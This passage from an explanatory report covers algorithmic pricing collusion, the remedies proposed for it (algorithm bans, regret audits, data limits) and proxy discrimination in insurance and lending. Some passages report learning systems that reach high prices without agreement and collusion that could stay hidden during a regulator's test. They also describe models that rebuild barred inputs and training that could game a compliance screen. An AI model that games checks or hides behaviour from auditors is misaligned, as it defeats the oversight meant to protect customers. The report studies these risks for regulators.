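units, with the same formula reversed for seller 2. The Nash price is 33.3 and the monopoly price is 50. Now suppose the two prices have tended to move together. Whenever seller 1 raised its price by 1, it lost 2 sales through its own increase and gained 1 through seller 2's, so its records show a loss of only 1. Its software concludes that sales are 100 − p₁ and recommends a price of 50. Seller 2's software makes the same mistake. Each seller underestimates how many customers it could win by cutting its price, and as long as both prices keep moving together, nothing in their records corrects the error.

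The misleading pattern can arise even if the prices do not move together at first. In the model, each seller starts by independently trying random prices around its own average. If both averages are similar and on the same side of the Nash price, the software then moves both prices in the same direction, which creates the pattern. With two sellers, at least a quarter of the possible starting averages lead to prices above the Nash level.

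In *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, Wu and Zeevi (2026) reach a more reassuring conclusion about similar software. In their model, sellers keep making random price changes instead of stopping after an initial period. If these changes remain large enough, each seller eventually sees the effect of its own price separately, and prices fall to the Nash level. With too few changes, prices can end up almost anywhere between competition and collusion.

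Wu and Zeevi also find that a seller that accounts for competitors' prices earns more than one that ignores them, whatever the other sellers do. Firms would then have a reason to switch to better software, and if they all did, the market would be competitive. This is a good reason to doubt that such high prices would last, but it applies only to firms that can get their competitors' prices and use them well. A firm whose profits are already high may also see no need to look for better software.

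### Evidence from petrol stations and rents

The best-known field study, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu, 2024), examines profit margins at German petrol stations, many of which began to use pricing software around 2017. According to Lee's summary, in places with two competing stations, margins rose after both had adopted the software, but not when only one had. The 2020 working-paper version put the increase at 28 per cent. It also found that margins began to rise about a year after both stations adopted the software, which would fit algorithms that take time to learn.

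The software probably weakened competition, because the working paper found no increase in margins at stations with no nearby competitor. Software that merely set prices more skilfully should have raised margins there too. But the researchers had no list of which stations used the software, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in a station's pricing, such as in how often it changed its prices. They also could not see what the software was doing. It may have learned to keep prices high, or its designers may have programmed it to match competitors.

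Calder-Wang and Kim studied American apartment rents from 2005 to 2019. Landlords who used pricing software raised rents more in good times and cut them more in bad times than other landlords did. But rents were also higher where more landlords used the software. Calder-Wang and Kim estimated that coordination among users added about $25 a month to an apartment's rent.

The rental evidence differs from the laboratory experiments because many landlords bought their software from the same supplier. The US Department of Justice's case against one supplier, RealPage, concerned the sharing of competitors' information. High rents could therefore come from pooled data or a common recommendation, without any independent learning. Baek and colleagues used Calder-Wang and Kim's estimates to simulate separate sellers in Boston and found that high rents could arise that way too. But their simulation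 treated actual rents as the competitive benchmark, so it cannot show whether Boston's tenants were already paying too much.

Fish and colleagues cite evidence that the share of pricing jobs involving AI has grown more than tenfold since 2010, and that firms which adopted AI pricing increased their markups faster. The software could have raised those markups just by identifying customers who would pay more, as the insurers' retention models do, even if competitors never reacted to one another.

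The experiments leave little doubt that several kinds of learning algorithm can reach high prices without instructions to collude, sometimes without retaliation or even data on competitors. It is much less certain how often this happens in real markets, because few researchers can observe both a firm's prices and the software that set them. It might or might not happen in car insurance. Insurers can react to competitors more easily because they can collect quotes from comparison sites, but the number of insurers and the different price for each customer make high prices harder to sustain. If their models did settle on high prices, each insurer could truthfully tell the regulator that it had chosen its prices alone.

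## Which remedies for algorithmic pricing hold up, tests of prices or limits on methods?

If two insurers' pricing models settled on high prices without any contact between the companies, the insurers probably would not have broken competition law. American and European law forbids competitors to agree on prices, but not high prices themselves. The main American statute against cartels, section 1 of the Sherman Act, bans contracts, combinations and conspiracies that unreasonably restrain trade. Judges read this as requiring an agreement, and Judge Richard Posner wrote that the section "does not require sellers to compete".

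Harrington (2019), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, explains why courts look for communication between firms. When people set prices, any strategy of punishing price cuts is in their heads, and a court that sees only the prices can't easily tell collusion from ordinary reactions to the market. The court also couldn't easily write an order to stop, since it can hardly tell a firm to ignore how its competitors will respond.

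Managers who buy learning algorithms separately, without expecting high prices to follow, have not communicated or agreed on anything. Harrington doubts that a court would accept that the algorithms themselves had a "meeting of minds". The US Department of Justice similarly wrote in 2017 that competitors who unknowingly bought identical pricing software would be unlikely to face liability. Brambilla (2025), in *Algorithmic Tacit Collusion*, finds a comparable gap in Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty.

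A British insurer would still owe its customers fair value under the Consumer Duty, which applies whether or not firms have agreed on prices. But its value assessment may rely on the prices of similar products, and if every insurer's model has settled on a high price, that comparison won't show that the insurer's own price is too high.

### Banning certain algorithms

Harrington argues that a pricing algorithm's strategy, unlike a person's, is in principle observable. He proposes an outright ban on pricing algorithms with properties that support high prices, whether or not there was any agreement. An investigator would establish a breach by reading the code, or by feeding the algorithm invented market data and watching how its prices respond.

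Harrington illustrates the idea with a market of two firms that can each charge a high or a low price. The law could ban any algorithm in this market whose price depends on the competitor's last price. A firm could still charge the high price but could not threaten to punish a price cut. He does not recommend this rule for real markets, where firms have good reasons to consider competitors' prices. He wants researchers to find better candidate rules by simulating many markets, comparing the algorithms that end up with high prices to those that end up with competitive prices, and then rerunning the simulations with the suspect properties forbidden.

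Choosing which properties to ban involves a trade-off between missing collusive algorithms and prohibiting competitive ones. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 algorithms in use are collusive. A narrow ban might cover 80 of the collusive algorithms (80 per cent) and 45 of the competitive ones (5 per cent). A broader ban that covered 95 per cent of the collusive algorithms and 30 per cent of the competitive ones would catch 15 more collusive algorithms, but also 225 more competitive ones.

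Harrington is hopeful that a good ban exists, because the useful features of pricing software seem to have little to do with collusion. Software helps a firm estimate demand, find the best price, adjust it quickly and tailor it to each customer. None of this requires the firm to influence what its competitors charge later. Tailoring prices also makes collusion harder, since competitors can't easily monitor a price that differs for every customer. He suggests that the Federal Trade Commission could enforce the ban under its existing power over "unfair methods of competition".

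Later experiments have weakened the case for banning algorithms that punish price cuts. Such a ban would miss algorithms that keep prices high without punishing anyone, such as Q-learning algorithms that stopped experimenting too soon and the simpler software that Baek and colleagues studied, which ignores competitors. It might also catch the wrong sellers. In Garra's replication with DeepSeek, the sellers that reacted more to their competitor's last price charged lower prices.

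Gathering the evidence would also be difficult. An investigator can read a small Q-learning algorithm's strategy from its table, but reading the code of a deep neural network reveals little, and Harrington accepts that investigators would usually have to rely on tests. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, object that a tester can try only a small fraction of the possible inputs, and that collusive behaviour could stay hidden during a test, as Volkswagen's emissions cheating did. Harrington replies to the first objection that a tester who cares only about reactions to competitors can hold costs and demand fixed and vary the competitors' prices. That is reasonable for an algorithm that looks at one round of prices, but much less so for a language model whose decision depends on 100 rounds of history and its own notes.

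### Auditing a seller's regret

Hartline and colleagues would audit a seller's records rather than restrict its algorithm. They reason that a seller is not colluding if it charges roughly the most profitable price, given what everyone else is doing at the time. A colluding seller holds its price above that level, so its records show regret, meaning profit it gave up by not charging the most profitable price.

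A seller's *calibrated regret* is the extra profit it would have earned under the best set of rules of the form "whenever you charged this price, charge that one instead".

The two-seller market from the previous section, where each product costs 1 to make, can show how an audit would work. Suppose seller 2 always charges the monopoly price of 1.925. In each of 1,000 rounds, with 100 customers per round, seller 1's algorithm charges 1.925 with a probability of 90 per cent and 1.66 with a probability of 10 per cent.

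1. **The seller keeps a log.** For every round, it records the probability its algorithm gave to each price, the price it actually charged and how much it sold. It does not need to record competitors' prices or hand over any code.
2. **The regulator estimates what would have happened at other prices.** Seller 1 tried 1.66 in about 100 rounds and sold 62.4 units each time. The regulator divides those sales by the 10 per cent probability, which gives 624, and counts the other 900 rounds as zero. The average over all rounds is 62.4. Dividing by the probability makes up for how rarely the seller tried the price.
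3. **The regulator looks for the best replacements.** Charging 1.66 in place of 1.925 would have raised profit by about 7.4 in each of 900 rounds. Averaged over all 1,000, seller 1's regret is about 6.7.
4. **The regulator gives the seller the benefit of the doubt about costs.** It may not know that the product costs 1, so it repeats the calculation for every cost in a plausible range and keeps the lowest regret it finds.
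5. **The regulator adds a margin of error and compares the total with a limit.** The margin is larger if the seller rarely experimented. The seller passes if the total is no more than twice the target the regulator has set.

If the regulator tests at 95 per cent confidence, a seller whose true regret is within the target passes at least 95 per cent of the time, provided its log contains enough experiments. A seller whose regret is at least double the target, even at the most favourable cost, fails at least 95 per cent of the time.

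A simpler audit would compare the seller's profit with what it would have earned by charging one price throughout, but this can miss more profitable prices for particular groups of customers. In an example from Hartline and colleagues, seller 1 can recognize customers who will pay only a little. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, the same price as seller 2, and earns about 17.8 per 100 customers. The best single price would earn about 17.7, so seller 1 would pass the simpler audit. But it could have earned 19.1 by lowering the 0.66 price to 0.60 and leaving the 0.30 price unchanged, and the calibrated audit counts that difference as regret.

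Passing the test means only that the seller's prices are consistent with competition for some plausible cost and some plausible beliefs about the market, which Hartline and colleagues call "plausible non-collusion". A seller can still charge a high price with no regret if costs are high or products differ a lot.

Failing the test does not prove collusion either, because a seller may just be bad at setting prices. Hartline and colleagues accept this but argue that a regulator can fairly require low regret, because known algorithms achieve it whatever competitors do. For customers, this requirement has an advantage over a ban on retaliation, because two algorithms stuck at a price of 1.925 after they stopped experimenting would fail the test even if neither had ever punished a price cut.

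Requiring sellers to experiment with prices may itself bring prices down. A seller can make almost any good algorithm auditable by having it choose a price at random in a small share of rounds. In Wu and Zeevi's model, enough random changes brought prices down to the Nash level, so a regulator that required a log it could audit might also prevent some high prices.

### Data and costs

The audit needs an enormous amount of data. With five possible prices, an algorithm that tries each at least 1 per cent of the time, 95 per cent confidence and a margin of error equal to 5 per cent of the highest price, Hartline and colleagues' formula requires about 1.4 billion pricing decisions. A petrol station that changed its price every hour would need about 160,000 years to make that many. The formula gives a worst-case guarantee, so fewer decisions might be enough in practice, but the method looks far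 better suited to online retailers than to petrol stations or landlords.

Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, removed the original audit's requirement that a seller occasionally try every price, including prices it had good reason to avoid. In the refined version, the regulator assumes the worst about any price the seller never tried, and the seller passes if its regret is still low. If a seller can't supply the exact probability of each price, the new audit also lets the regulator estimate it from how often that price appears within a period, as long as the algorithm changes slowly.

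Uncertainty about sellers' costs is a more serious weakness. In the two-seller market, a seller facing a competitor at 1.925 would have no regret about charging 1.925 if its product cost 1.53 to make. Its real cost is 1, but it would pass if the regulator considered costs as high as 1.53 plausible. The 2025 paper reports the same problem in simulations with Q-learning sellers. The audit caught their high prices when the regulator knew the cost fairly precisely and missed them when the permitted range extended far above it. Hartline and colleagues therefore want regulators to investigate what costs are reasonable in each industry, which brings back some of the case-by-case judgement that a fixed test was supposed to avoid. For car insurance, a regulator would have to estimate each driver's expected claims, which insurers know far more about.

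### Harm that one seller's records cannot show

Auditing one seller at a time can also miss harm that depends on how several firms' prices move together. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* for auctions in which the highest bidder wins.

Suppose two bidders each bid an amount between 0 and 1, with every amount equally likely. If they bid independently, the highest bid averages 2/3. If their bids are always identical, it averages 1/2, so the seller loses a quarter of the revenue. Each bidder's own bids are spread evenly between 0 and 1 in both cases, so neither bidder's records alone can distinguish them. Xu and colleagues prove that a test that uses only one bidder's history catches this kind of harm no more often than it raises false alarms. If it wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest bidders, it also flags only 5 per cent of harmful ones, however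 much data it has.

The same arithmetic applies to customers who take the cheaper of two quotes. If each insurer's quote is equally likely to be anywhere from £300 to £600, the cheaper one averages £400 when the quotes are independent and £450 when they are identical. The customer pays £50 more on average when the quotes are identical, even though neither insurer has raised its average price.

The result for regret audits is weaker. Coordinated bidders have some regret, but so do honest bidders, because they bid somewhat erratically, and a regulator has to set its limit high enough for honest bidders to pass. Xu and colleagues found in simulations that coordinated bidders had no more regret than honest ones, but they have not proved this in general.

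They also looked for coordinated bidding in language models by running 20 models from 19 developers, each with three prompts, in a simulated auction. After controlling for the details of each auction, they found a correlation of 0.053 between the bids of two agents running the same model, and 0.0001 between those of agents running different models. The first figure is small but clearly above zero, so firms that buy the same model may coordinate slightly without knowing it. The correlation fell as the researchers raised the models' temperature, a setting that makes their answers more random.

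A regulator could compare bidders with one another, which worked very well in simulations. It may not work in real markets, where even honest bidders' bids are often correlated. Xu and colleagues examined 77,684 bids by 39 companies competing to assemble blocks of transactions for the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. To keep false alarms at 5 per cent, a test would have to ignore any correlation below a threshold between 0.50 and 0.81. Collecting more data would not lower the threshold, because the honest bids really are correlated. One reason is that a single operator may lawfully bid under several names.

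Xu and colleagues conclude that regulators should count the independent decision-makers in a market instead of trying to identify conspiracies. In one day's Ethereum data, 40 bidding identities belonged to 23 groups, and grouping them this way more than tripled a standard measure of market concentration. An insurance regulator could similarly ask how many different pricing models the brands on a comparison site use. But it could not decide what to do next from the count alone, because in Lee's experiments a mixture of models did not reliably produce lower prices than a single one.

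### Changing what sellers earn

Remedies can also act on the sellers' incentives. Garra compared three ways to influence language-model sellers in the two-seller market. The sellers ran on DeepSeek-V3.1 and received one of Fish and colleagues' two sets of instructions, with one set stressing profit protection and the other mentioning undercutting.

The mildest remedy was a warning in the prompt that somebody was monitoring the market. In the next remedy, the program running the market deducted expected damages from each seller's profit. The damages grew with the size and duration of the overcharge, and the chance of detection rose with the average price. The sellers saw only their reduced profit, not the formula, and a search of their written plans found no clear sign that any of them had noticed a regulator. The last remedy added a third seller that charged a random price around 1.47, close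 to the original Nash price.

| Remedy | Average price, instructions to protect profit | Collusion index | Runs above the Nash price | Average price, instructions mentioning undercutting | Collusion index | Runs above the Nash price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.730 | 0.569 | 7 of 7 | 1.398 | −0.166 | 2 of 7 |
| Warning in the prompt | 1.582 | 0.242 | 6 of 7 | 1.453 | −0.044 | 4 of 7 |
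| Damages scaled to the overcharge | 1.508 | 0.080 | 3 of 7 | 1.432 | −0.091 | 2 of 7 |
| Added seller | 1.325 | −0.367 | 0 of 7 | 1.290 | −0.571 | 0 of 7 |

The warning cut the index by more than half where prices had been high, but six of the seven runs still ended above the Nash price. Where prices had been low, they were slightly higher with the warning than without it. This difference could easily be chance, but it gives no reason to think a warning helps where sellers already compete. Damages brought high prices down nearly to the Nash level and took only about 5 per cent of the sellers' profit on average in the last 50 rounds.

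Garra calls these results exploratory because each figure comes from seven runs of one model. The results probably also exaggerate the benefit of every remedy. The seven runs without a remedy come from a set of 21. All seven ended above the Nash price, but only nine of the other 14 did. The baseline was therefore probably high by chance, and some of the apparent improvement would have appeared in new runs even without a remedy. Garra's experiments cost about $100 in total, so other researchers could repeat them with many more runs and newer models.

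Damages would be harder to use outside a simulation. The program had the exact Nash price and deducted damages in every round, so the sellers could learn from them. A real regulator has to estimate the competitive price, and a court may award damages years after the overcharge, when the firm has retrained its model many times. A firm could reproduce the experiment's conditions by subtracting expected damages from the model's reward during training, but it would have to work out those damages itself. Scaled damages still have the advantage over fixed fines that they had in the earlier insurer example.

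Adding a seller had the largest effect, but it is the least practical remedy because a regulator can't usually order a new company into a market. The effect may also depend on the kind of seller. Garra's third seller chose prices at random and was not trying to make a profit, while the third patient language-model seller in Keppo and colleagues' experiments pushed prices up. The negative index also doesn't prove that the market is healthy, since prices below the competitive benchmark may not last if sellers have to earn a normal profit.

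### Limits on shared data

Regulators have so far mostly restricted the data that pricing software uses. The leading American case is against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The Department of Justice could point to an exchange of information between landlords, so it did not have to argue that independent learning is illegal.

The Department of Justice and RealPage announced a settlement in November 2025. It sets separate rules for running the software to recommend rents for particular flats and for training the models behind it. With limited exceptions, RealPage may not use competitors' nonpublic data to recommend a rent, according to the Department of Justice (2025). It may train its models on such data only if the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from leases still in effect. REBusinessOnline's *Justice Department, RealPage Settle Lawsuit Over Use of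 Revenue Management Software* adds that the models may not estimate geographic effects for any area smaller than a state.

The Department of Justice announced that RealPage also accepted a court-appointed monitor. The terms last seven years but can end after four if the department considers further oversight unnecessary, according to the law firm Reed Smith. A federal judge in North Carolina has since approved the settlement, WSOC-TV reports. RealPage paid the government no damages and admitted no wrongdoing, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *New limits for a rent algorithm*.

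Renters did get money from a separate private case, in which they accused dozens of landlords of fixing rents through the software. Law360's *Judge Gives Final OK To $360M In RealPage Class Deals* reports that a federal judge in Tennessee gave final approval to settlements worth about $360 million. A legal expert quoted by Strupp (2026), in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, warned that this might not resolve the issue of algorithmic pricing.

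The age limit makes sense as a way to stop coordination. A landlord that knows what its competitors are charging today can match them, while year-old rents are a poor guide to what those competitors plan now. Old data are still useful for estimating how tenants respond to price, which is the legitimate purpose of the software. A monitor can also check a dataset's age and source much more easily than it can judge whether a rent is competitive.

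However, RealPage could comply with every term without rents changing. The limits still allow the software to learn from advertised rents, and Baek and colleagues' simulation of Boston suggests that separate sellers might reach high prices without pooling any data. RealPage disputes that pooling did harm. Its lawyer told Fortune (2025) that its use of anonymized nonpublic data had led to lower rents and fewer vacancies, but Calder-Wang and Kim's estimate of the effect on rents is evidence against that claim.

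Prices can also help show whether firms illegally agreed to use the same software. In research described in Economic Policy's *Protecting consumers from AI-powered collusion*, Harrington works out that under such an agreement, the prices the software sets would rise as more firms adopted it, and adopters would on average charge more than other firms. A court could weigh this pattern alongside other evidence. Calder-Wang and Kim's findings on rents fit the first of these effects. Because the test looks for an agreement, it does not cover algorithms that learn separately.

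### State laws and the case against blanket bans

California and New York passed laws on shared pricing software in 2025, and both took effect around the end of that year. California's law covers pricing tools that two or more firms use and that draw on competitors' data. Firms may not use such a tool as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or coerce anyone into adopting its recommended prices. New York's law applies only to housing. It forbids landlords to set rents with software that collects and analyses data from several owners and recommends what to charge.

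San Francisco's 2024 ban on rent-setting software covers only programs that use competitors' nonpublic data, so a landlord may still use one that relies on the landlord's own records and public listings. In their 2025 paper, Hartline and colleagues nonetheless treat it as an outright ban on algorithms and object that it excludes software that would increase competition.

Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, argue more generally against laws of this kind. They prove that when a good learning algorithm plays against others from a broad class, in some situations its choices inevitably come to carry useful information about what the others are doing. A law that forbade all such implicit exchange would forbid good learning, including the kind that leads to competitive prices.

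A simplified version of their proof shows why. Suppose a seller has three options over 100 rounds, and market conditions change halfway through.

| Option | Profit per round, rounds 1–50 | Profit per round, rounds 51–100 | Total if used throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | −1 | −25 |
| B | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No single option makes a profit overall. But an algorithm with no calibrated regret has to earn at least 25, because it must use A at first and switch to B soon enough after the change. To do that, its choices must follow the market. When a competitor's behaviour causes the change, those choices reflect what the competitor is doing.

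The proof is convincing against a total ban on implicit communication but less relevant to the laws now in force. California's and New York's laws are aimed at software that several firms share, and neither stops a seller from learning from its own sales, though Hartline and colleagues describe both as complete bans on algorithms. A bill introduced in the US Senate in January 2025 comes closer to the ban they argue against, since they read it as prohibiting every channel of communication between algorithms. The theorem also concerns specially constructed situations, which they concede may not be typical. They support some rules about methods, recommending closer scrutiny of shared vendors and of data flows that combine competitors' information, together with legal protection for algorithms that pass an audit.

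### Limits on when prices may change

Fuel regulators have tried a simpler kind of process rule, which restricts when sellers may change their prices but not what they charge. A 2011 Austrian rule let petrol stations raise prices only once a day, at noon, but cut them at any time. Western Australia's once-a-day rule is stricter because it also limits price cuts.

Such rules are easy to enforce, because anyone with a record of prices can spot a breach without knowing how a station's software works. But they may not lower prices. Under a rule like Austria's, a station that sets its noon price too low must wait a day to raise it, while one that sets it too high can cut it an hour later. A station's software could therefore learn to start high every noon. The rule also gives every station the same moment to raise its price, which makes it easier for them to do so together.

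The effects of Western Australia's rule are still disputed. Most academic studies link it to higher prices, but the country's competition regulator has argued with economists about it for years, according to Conjeaud and colleagues. Their simulations also give reason to doubt the rule, since making sellers update together tended to strengthen collusion.

Conjeaud and colleagues suggest the opposite policy, which is to delay algorithms' updates at random. This would be cheap, and a regulator could check it from the timing of price changes. Judging by the simulations, though, delays would do little where sellers can see each other's current prices, as petrol stations can from roadside signs.

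## Can rules about inputs and methods constrain a system that finds new strategies?

A rule that limits when petrol stations may raise prices is easy to enforce, but a station's software can learn to profit while obeying it. Other process rules carry the same risk. Regulators also write precise limits into law, require risk assessments and audits, and forbid firms to use certain facts. There is evidence on how well each of these works.

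### How a model rebuilds a barred input

In 2019 a man complained that the Apple Card had given him a credit limit 20 times higher than his wife's. Goldman Sachs, the bank behind the card, replied that its algorithms "do not know your gender". In *The Input Fallacy*, Gillis (2022) argues that this defence means little, because a person's other data usually contains the information the lender left out.

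Suppose male drivers cost a car insurer £500 a year in claims and female drivers £300, whatever their job. Men make up 90% of engineers and 10% of nurses. The law bars the insurer from using sex, so its model uses only the job. It learns that engineers cost 0.9 × £500 + 0.1 × £300, or £480 on average, and that nurses cost £320. If premiums match these predictions, a female engineer pays £160 more than a female nurse, though both cost the same to insure. Lawyers call this proxy discrimination, because the job stands in for sex. It can happen without anyone intending it, because training rewards accurate predictions and using the job makes them more accurate.

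*Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) reports the same effect in a simulation where men and women differ in how likely they are to smoke. Leaving sex out of the model still produced discriminatory premiums, because smoking status partly indicated sex. The paper examines a remedy called a "discrimination-free" premium. In the example above, the insurer would estimate costs separately for men and women in each job, then average the two estimates using the same weights for everybody. If half of all drivers are men, engineers and nurses would both pay £400. But the insurer needs data on sex to calculate this, so a rule against collecting that data would make the correction harder.

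### Removing inputs from a lending model

A regulator could also ban the use of job as an input, and then any other input that stands in for sex. Gillis tested how far this approach can go with a simulated mortgage lender. She used about 3,000 mortgage applications from the Boston area in 1990, each with more than 40 facts, such as the applicant's debts and credit history. The records do not show who later defaulted, so she estimated each applicant's risk of default from lenders' decisions to approve or reject, scaled the estimates to match known default rates, and simulated the defaults. She then trained a model on 2,000 borrowers and applied it to another 2,000.

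She first checked whether the other inputs revealed facts that American lenders generally may not use, and found that they did. Given one married and one unmarried applicant chosen at random, a model trained on those inputs could tell which was which about 90 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. For older and younger applicants, the figure was 84 per cent.

When Gillis excluded race from the model, the median minority borrower had a higher predicted risk than the median white borrower, and so would have paid more for a loan. Also removing the ten inputs most correlated with race narrowed the gap but did not close it. Part of the narrowing occurred because the model had less information, which made its predictions for all borrowers more alike. Checking each input's correlation with race also misses combinations of inputs that can reveal it.

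The results describe predicted risk in a simulation, not prices that anyone paid, and the simulated defaults reflect any bias in lenders' 1990 decisions. One of Gillis's supporting claims is also doubtful, though her main finding does not depend on it. She writes that ordinary loan data predict whether a borrower is Black better than postcodes do, but the accuracy scores printed with the claim show the opposite.

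A stricter rule would let lenders use only inputs from an approved list. In the simulation, a short list of traditional inputs made predictions less accurate. People without a conventional credit history could be hurt most by such a list. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau found that one lender's model, which used nontraditional data, approved 27 per cent more applicants than a traditional model, with average interest rates 16 per cent lower.

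Barring an input can even widen the gap it was meant to close. Gillis describes a lender that cannot observe ability and relies on college attendance instead, in a world where colleges discriminate against minority applicants. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there are 800 white and 200 minority borrowers. Half of each group have high ability and a 5 per cent risk of default, and the other half have a 15 per cent risk. All the high-ability white borrowers went to college, but only half the high-ability minority borrowers did, and nobody else went.

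| | White borrowers | Minority borrowers |
|---|---|---|
| True average risk | 10% | 10% |
| Average prediction without race | 9.5% | 11.8% |
| Average prediction with race | 10% | 10% |

Without race as an input, the model counts a missing degree equally against every borrower, but with race it can learn that a missing degree reveals less about minority borrowers. American law probably would not let a lender use race in this way, even to reduce a disparity. Gillis claims only that nobody can tell in advance whether including race will help.

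One compromise is to train the model with the protected characteristic and then enter the same value for everybody when it sets prices. *Orthogonalizing Inputs* (Gillis 2024) finds this unreliable too. When many inputs are correlated, different models may rely on different ones, so the same correction can leave different price gaps between groups.

Gillis would have regulators test results instead of restricting inputs. A regulator would run each lender's pricing model on the same set of hypothetical borrowers, then check whether similar borrowers get similar prices and whether disparities are larger than under the lender's old method. Gillis leaves open how large a disparity the law should allow, which is the hardest part. Her case against input rules is strong if they are meant to reduce disparities. If they are meant only to stop lenders from treating race as a reason, barring the input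 still achieves something, though less than it appears to.

### Europe's ban on pricing by sex

Insurers in the European Union have worked under such a ban since 21 December 2012. According to Mabbett's *What is the point of banning discrimination on grounds of sex*, the European Commission first proposed one in 2003 but dropped it. Under the compromise that followed, insurers could charge men and women different prices if they published statistics that justified the difference. The Belgian consumer association Test-Achats challenged this, and in March 2011 the European Court of Justice ruled in its favour.

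Early reports on British car premiums conflict. In January 2013 Uswitch (2013), a comparison site, warned of a 50 per cent rise for young women who had just passed their test. Newcastle University (2016) cites a study by another site, GoCompare, of 7 million quotes over the year to November 2013, which found that premiums fell by £146 overall and rose only for women aged 17 to 20, by £9. The two sites looked at different periods and customers, and neither separated the effect of the ban from other influences on premiums.

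Men often still pay more than women for car insurance. *Observing and Recommending from a Social Web with Biases* (2016) recounts that the economist Stephen McDonald found this in 2015 for men under 50 and pointed to job titles as an explanation. Civil engineers, who are mostly men, paid 13 per cent more than average, while dental nurses, who are mostly women, paid 10 per cent less. The rating agency Fitch disagreed that insurers were using jobs as a substitute for sex, arguing that a job reveals how and when somebody drives (Actuarial Post, *Occupation not a proxy for gender in UK motor insurance*). In a survey from before the ruling took effect, owners of mobile discos, who probably drive late at night, paid the highest premiums, and ship pilots paid less than some nurses.

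Both can be right, since a job may reveal both driving habits and sex. A better test would be whether insurers gave jobs more weight after the ban than each job's claims justified. Raw averages cannot settle the question. Which?'s *Mr, Mrs, Miss or Ms* reports that in early 2025 drivers who chose "Mr" on one comparison site got average quotes of £1,695, against £720 for "Ms", but much of that difference probably reflects age, convictions and mileage. Which? also states that "Mr" costs more at every age, but in its figures from a second site, 50-year-olds who chose "Miss" got higher quotes than those who chose "Mr".

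*Testing software for non-discrimination* (Rondina, Vetrò and colleagues, 2025) reports a controlled test of an Italian comparison site. The researchers submitted 7,680 queries in January 2024 using invented drivers, and compared pairs of drivers who differed in a single fact.

| Change to the driver | Median change in cheapest quote | Pairs within €5 of each other |
|---|---|---|
| None (same query twice) | €0 | 98% |
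| Woman instead of man | €0 | 89% |
| Born in Morocco instead of Milan | +€125 | 0% |
| Born in China instead of Milan | +€103 | 10% |
| Lives in Naples instead of Milan | +€147 | 31% |

Changing the driver's sex usually did not change the price, so insurers seem largely to obey the ban on pricing by sex. The birthplace results are more troubling, because EU law forbids surcharges based on nationality, but an insurer that prices by birthplace instead still charges many foreigners more.

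The same test could not detect the engineer's £160, because it holds the job constant and changes only the sex, and in that example male and female engineers pay the same. Under the interpretation in *Balance and Fairness through Multicalibration in Nonlife Insurance Pricing* (2026), European law requires only that a man and a woman who are alike in every other respect pay the same, and insurers may still use factors that correlate with sex. To find proxy discrimination, a regulator would have to compare what men and women actually pay, after allowing for differences it considers legitimate.

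### Searching for gaps in the text

A pricing model can get around a barred input without searching for a workaround. Other systems can search the wording of a law for workarounds directly, and researchers have tried this with tax law. If a taxpayer has 50 legal options, such as forming a certain kind of company or delaying a sale, and a scheme combines any four of them, there are 230,300 possible schemes. An adviser spending an hour on each would need more than a century of working days, but a computer can check them all if someone has put the law into a form it can process.

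*Can AI expose tax loopholes?* (2025) describes a prototype that looks for tax avoidance schemes. In outline, people or language models translate legal provisions into formal rules, and the system simulates what a taxpayer could do under them and describes the structure of any scheme it finds. The prototype exposed a loophole in one worked example. The bottleneck was the translation, which even large language models did too poorly.

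In *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) gave language models American tax problems in words, without the translation step. They tested whether the models could check a known strategy, fill in the missing parts of an incomplete one and devise a complete one from scratch. One model devised an apparently new strategy. A single find does not show how often models succeed, but language models have improved a great deal since 2025, so they can probably do more now than either study found.

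Both groups of researchers want governments to use these tools. A finance ministry could search a draft law for gaps before parliament votes on it, and the prototype's designers suggest storing the results in a public database. Searching would help most with gaps that a small change of wording can close. But taxpayers can run the same search, and they need only one gap that the ministry missed. They could also look in the public database for gaps that parliament had not yet closed.

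An insurer's pricing model can do something similar without reading any law. If the insurer's staff program the legal limits as constraints and train the model to maximize profit, training searches for the most profitable prices within those constraints. The model can still use any strategy the drafters forgot to forbid, including the brand cycling described earlier if it controls the brands.

### Anti-avoidance rules

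This problem arose in tax law long before it arose in computing. In 1928 an American, Evelyn Gregory, wanted to take shares out of a company she owned without paying the tax due on a dividend. She set up a second company, moved the shares into it, dissolved it within a week and treated the result as a corporate reorganization, which the law taxed more lightly. Every step followed the statute, but the Supreme Court ruled against her in 1935 because the second company had no business purpose.

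Legislatures have since written the idea into statutes. A 2010 American law requires that, where the doctrine applies, a transaction meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position apart from its tax effects, and that the taxpayer have a substantial purpose other than saving tax. The penalty is 20 per cent of the unpaid tax, or 40 per cent if the taxpayer did not disclose the relevant facts. Britain's 2013 General Anti-Abuse Rule applies to arrangements that have a tax advantage as a main purpose, if entering into them "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action".

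A general anti-avoidance rule closes gaps that nobody has found yet, however many schemes a computer can try. But a taxpayer who has obeyed every specific provision may still owe the tax, and cannot be sure until a court decides. In Kaplow's terms, the legislature has put a standard behind its rules, and everyone who comes near the boundary pays for advice. Some people will also give up arrangements that a court would have allowed. Britain limits these problems by setting a high threshold for applying the rule and requiring the tax authority to consult an independent panel first.

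As with defeat devices, a test of purpose is hard to apply to a learned optimizer, because its owner may have wanted only higher profit. Tests worded around circumstances or effects suit machines better. The British test is partly objective, since it depends on what a reasonable person would conclude from the circumstances, and the first half of the American test concerns only the transaction's effects.

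An engineer cannot program "a reasonable course of action" as a constraint, though, so the insurer has to review what the model has learned and reject strategies that would fail the test. A language model could help by screening strategies against the rule's wording, but training the pricing model to pass this screen would give it another measure to game.

### Do audits and risk assessments change results?

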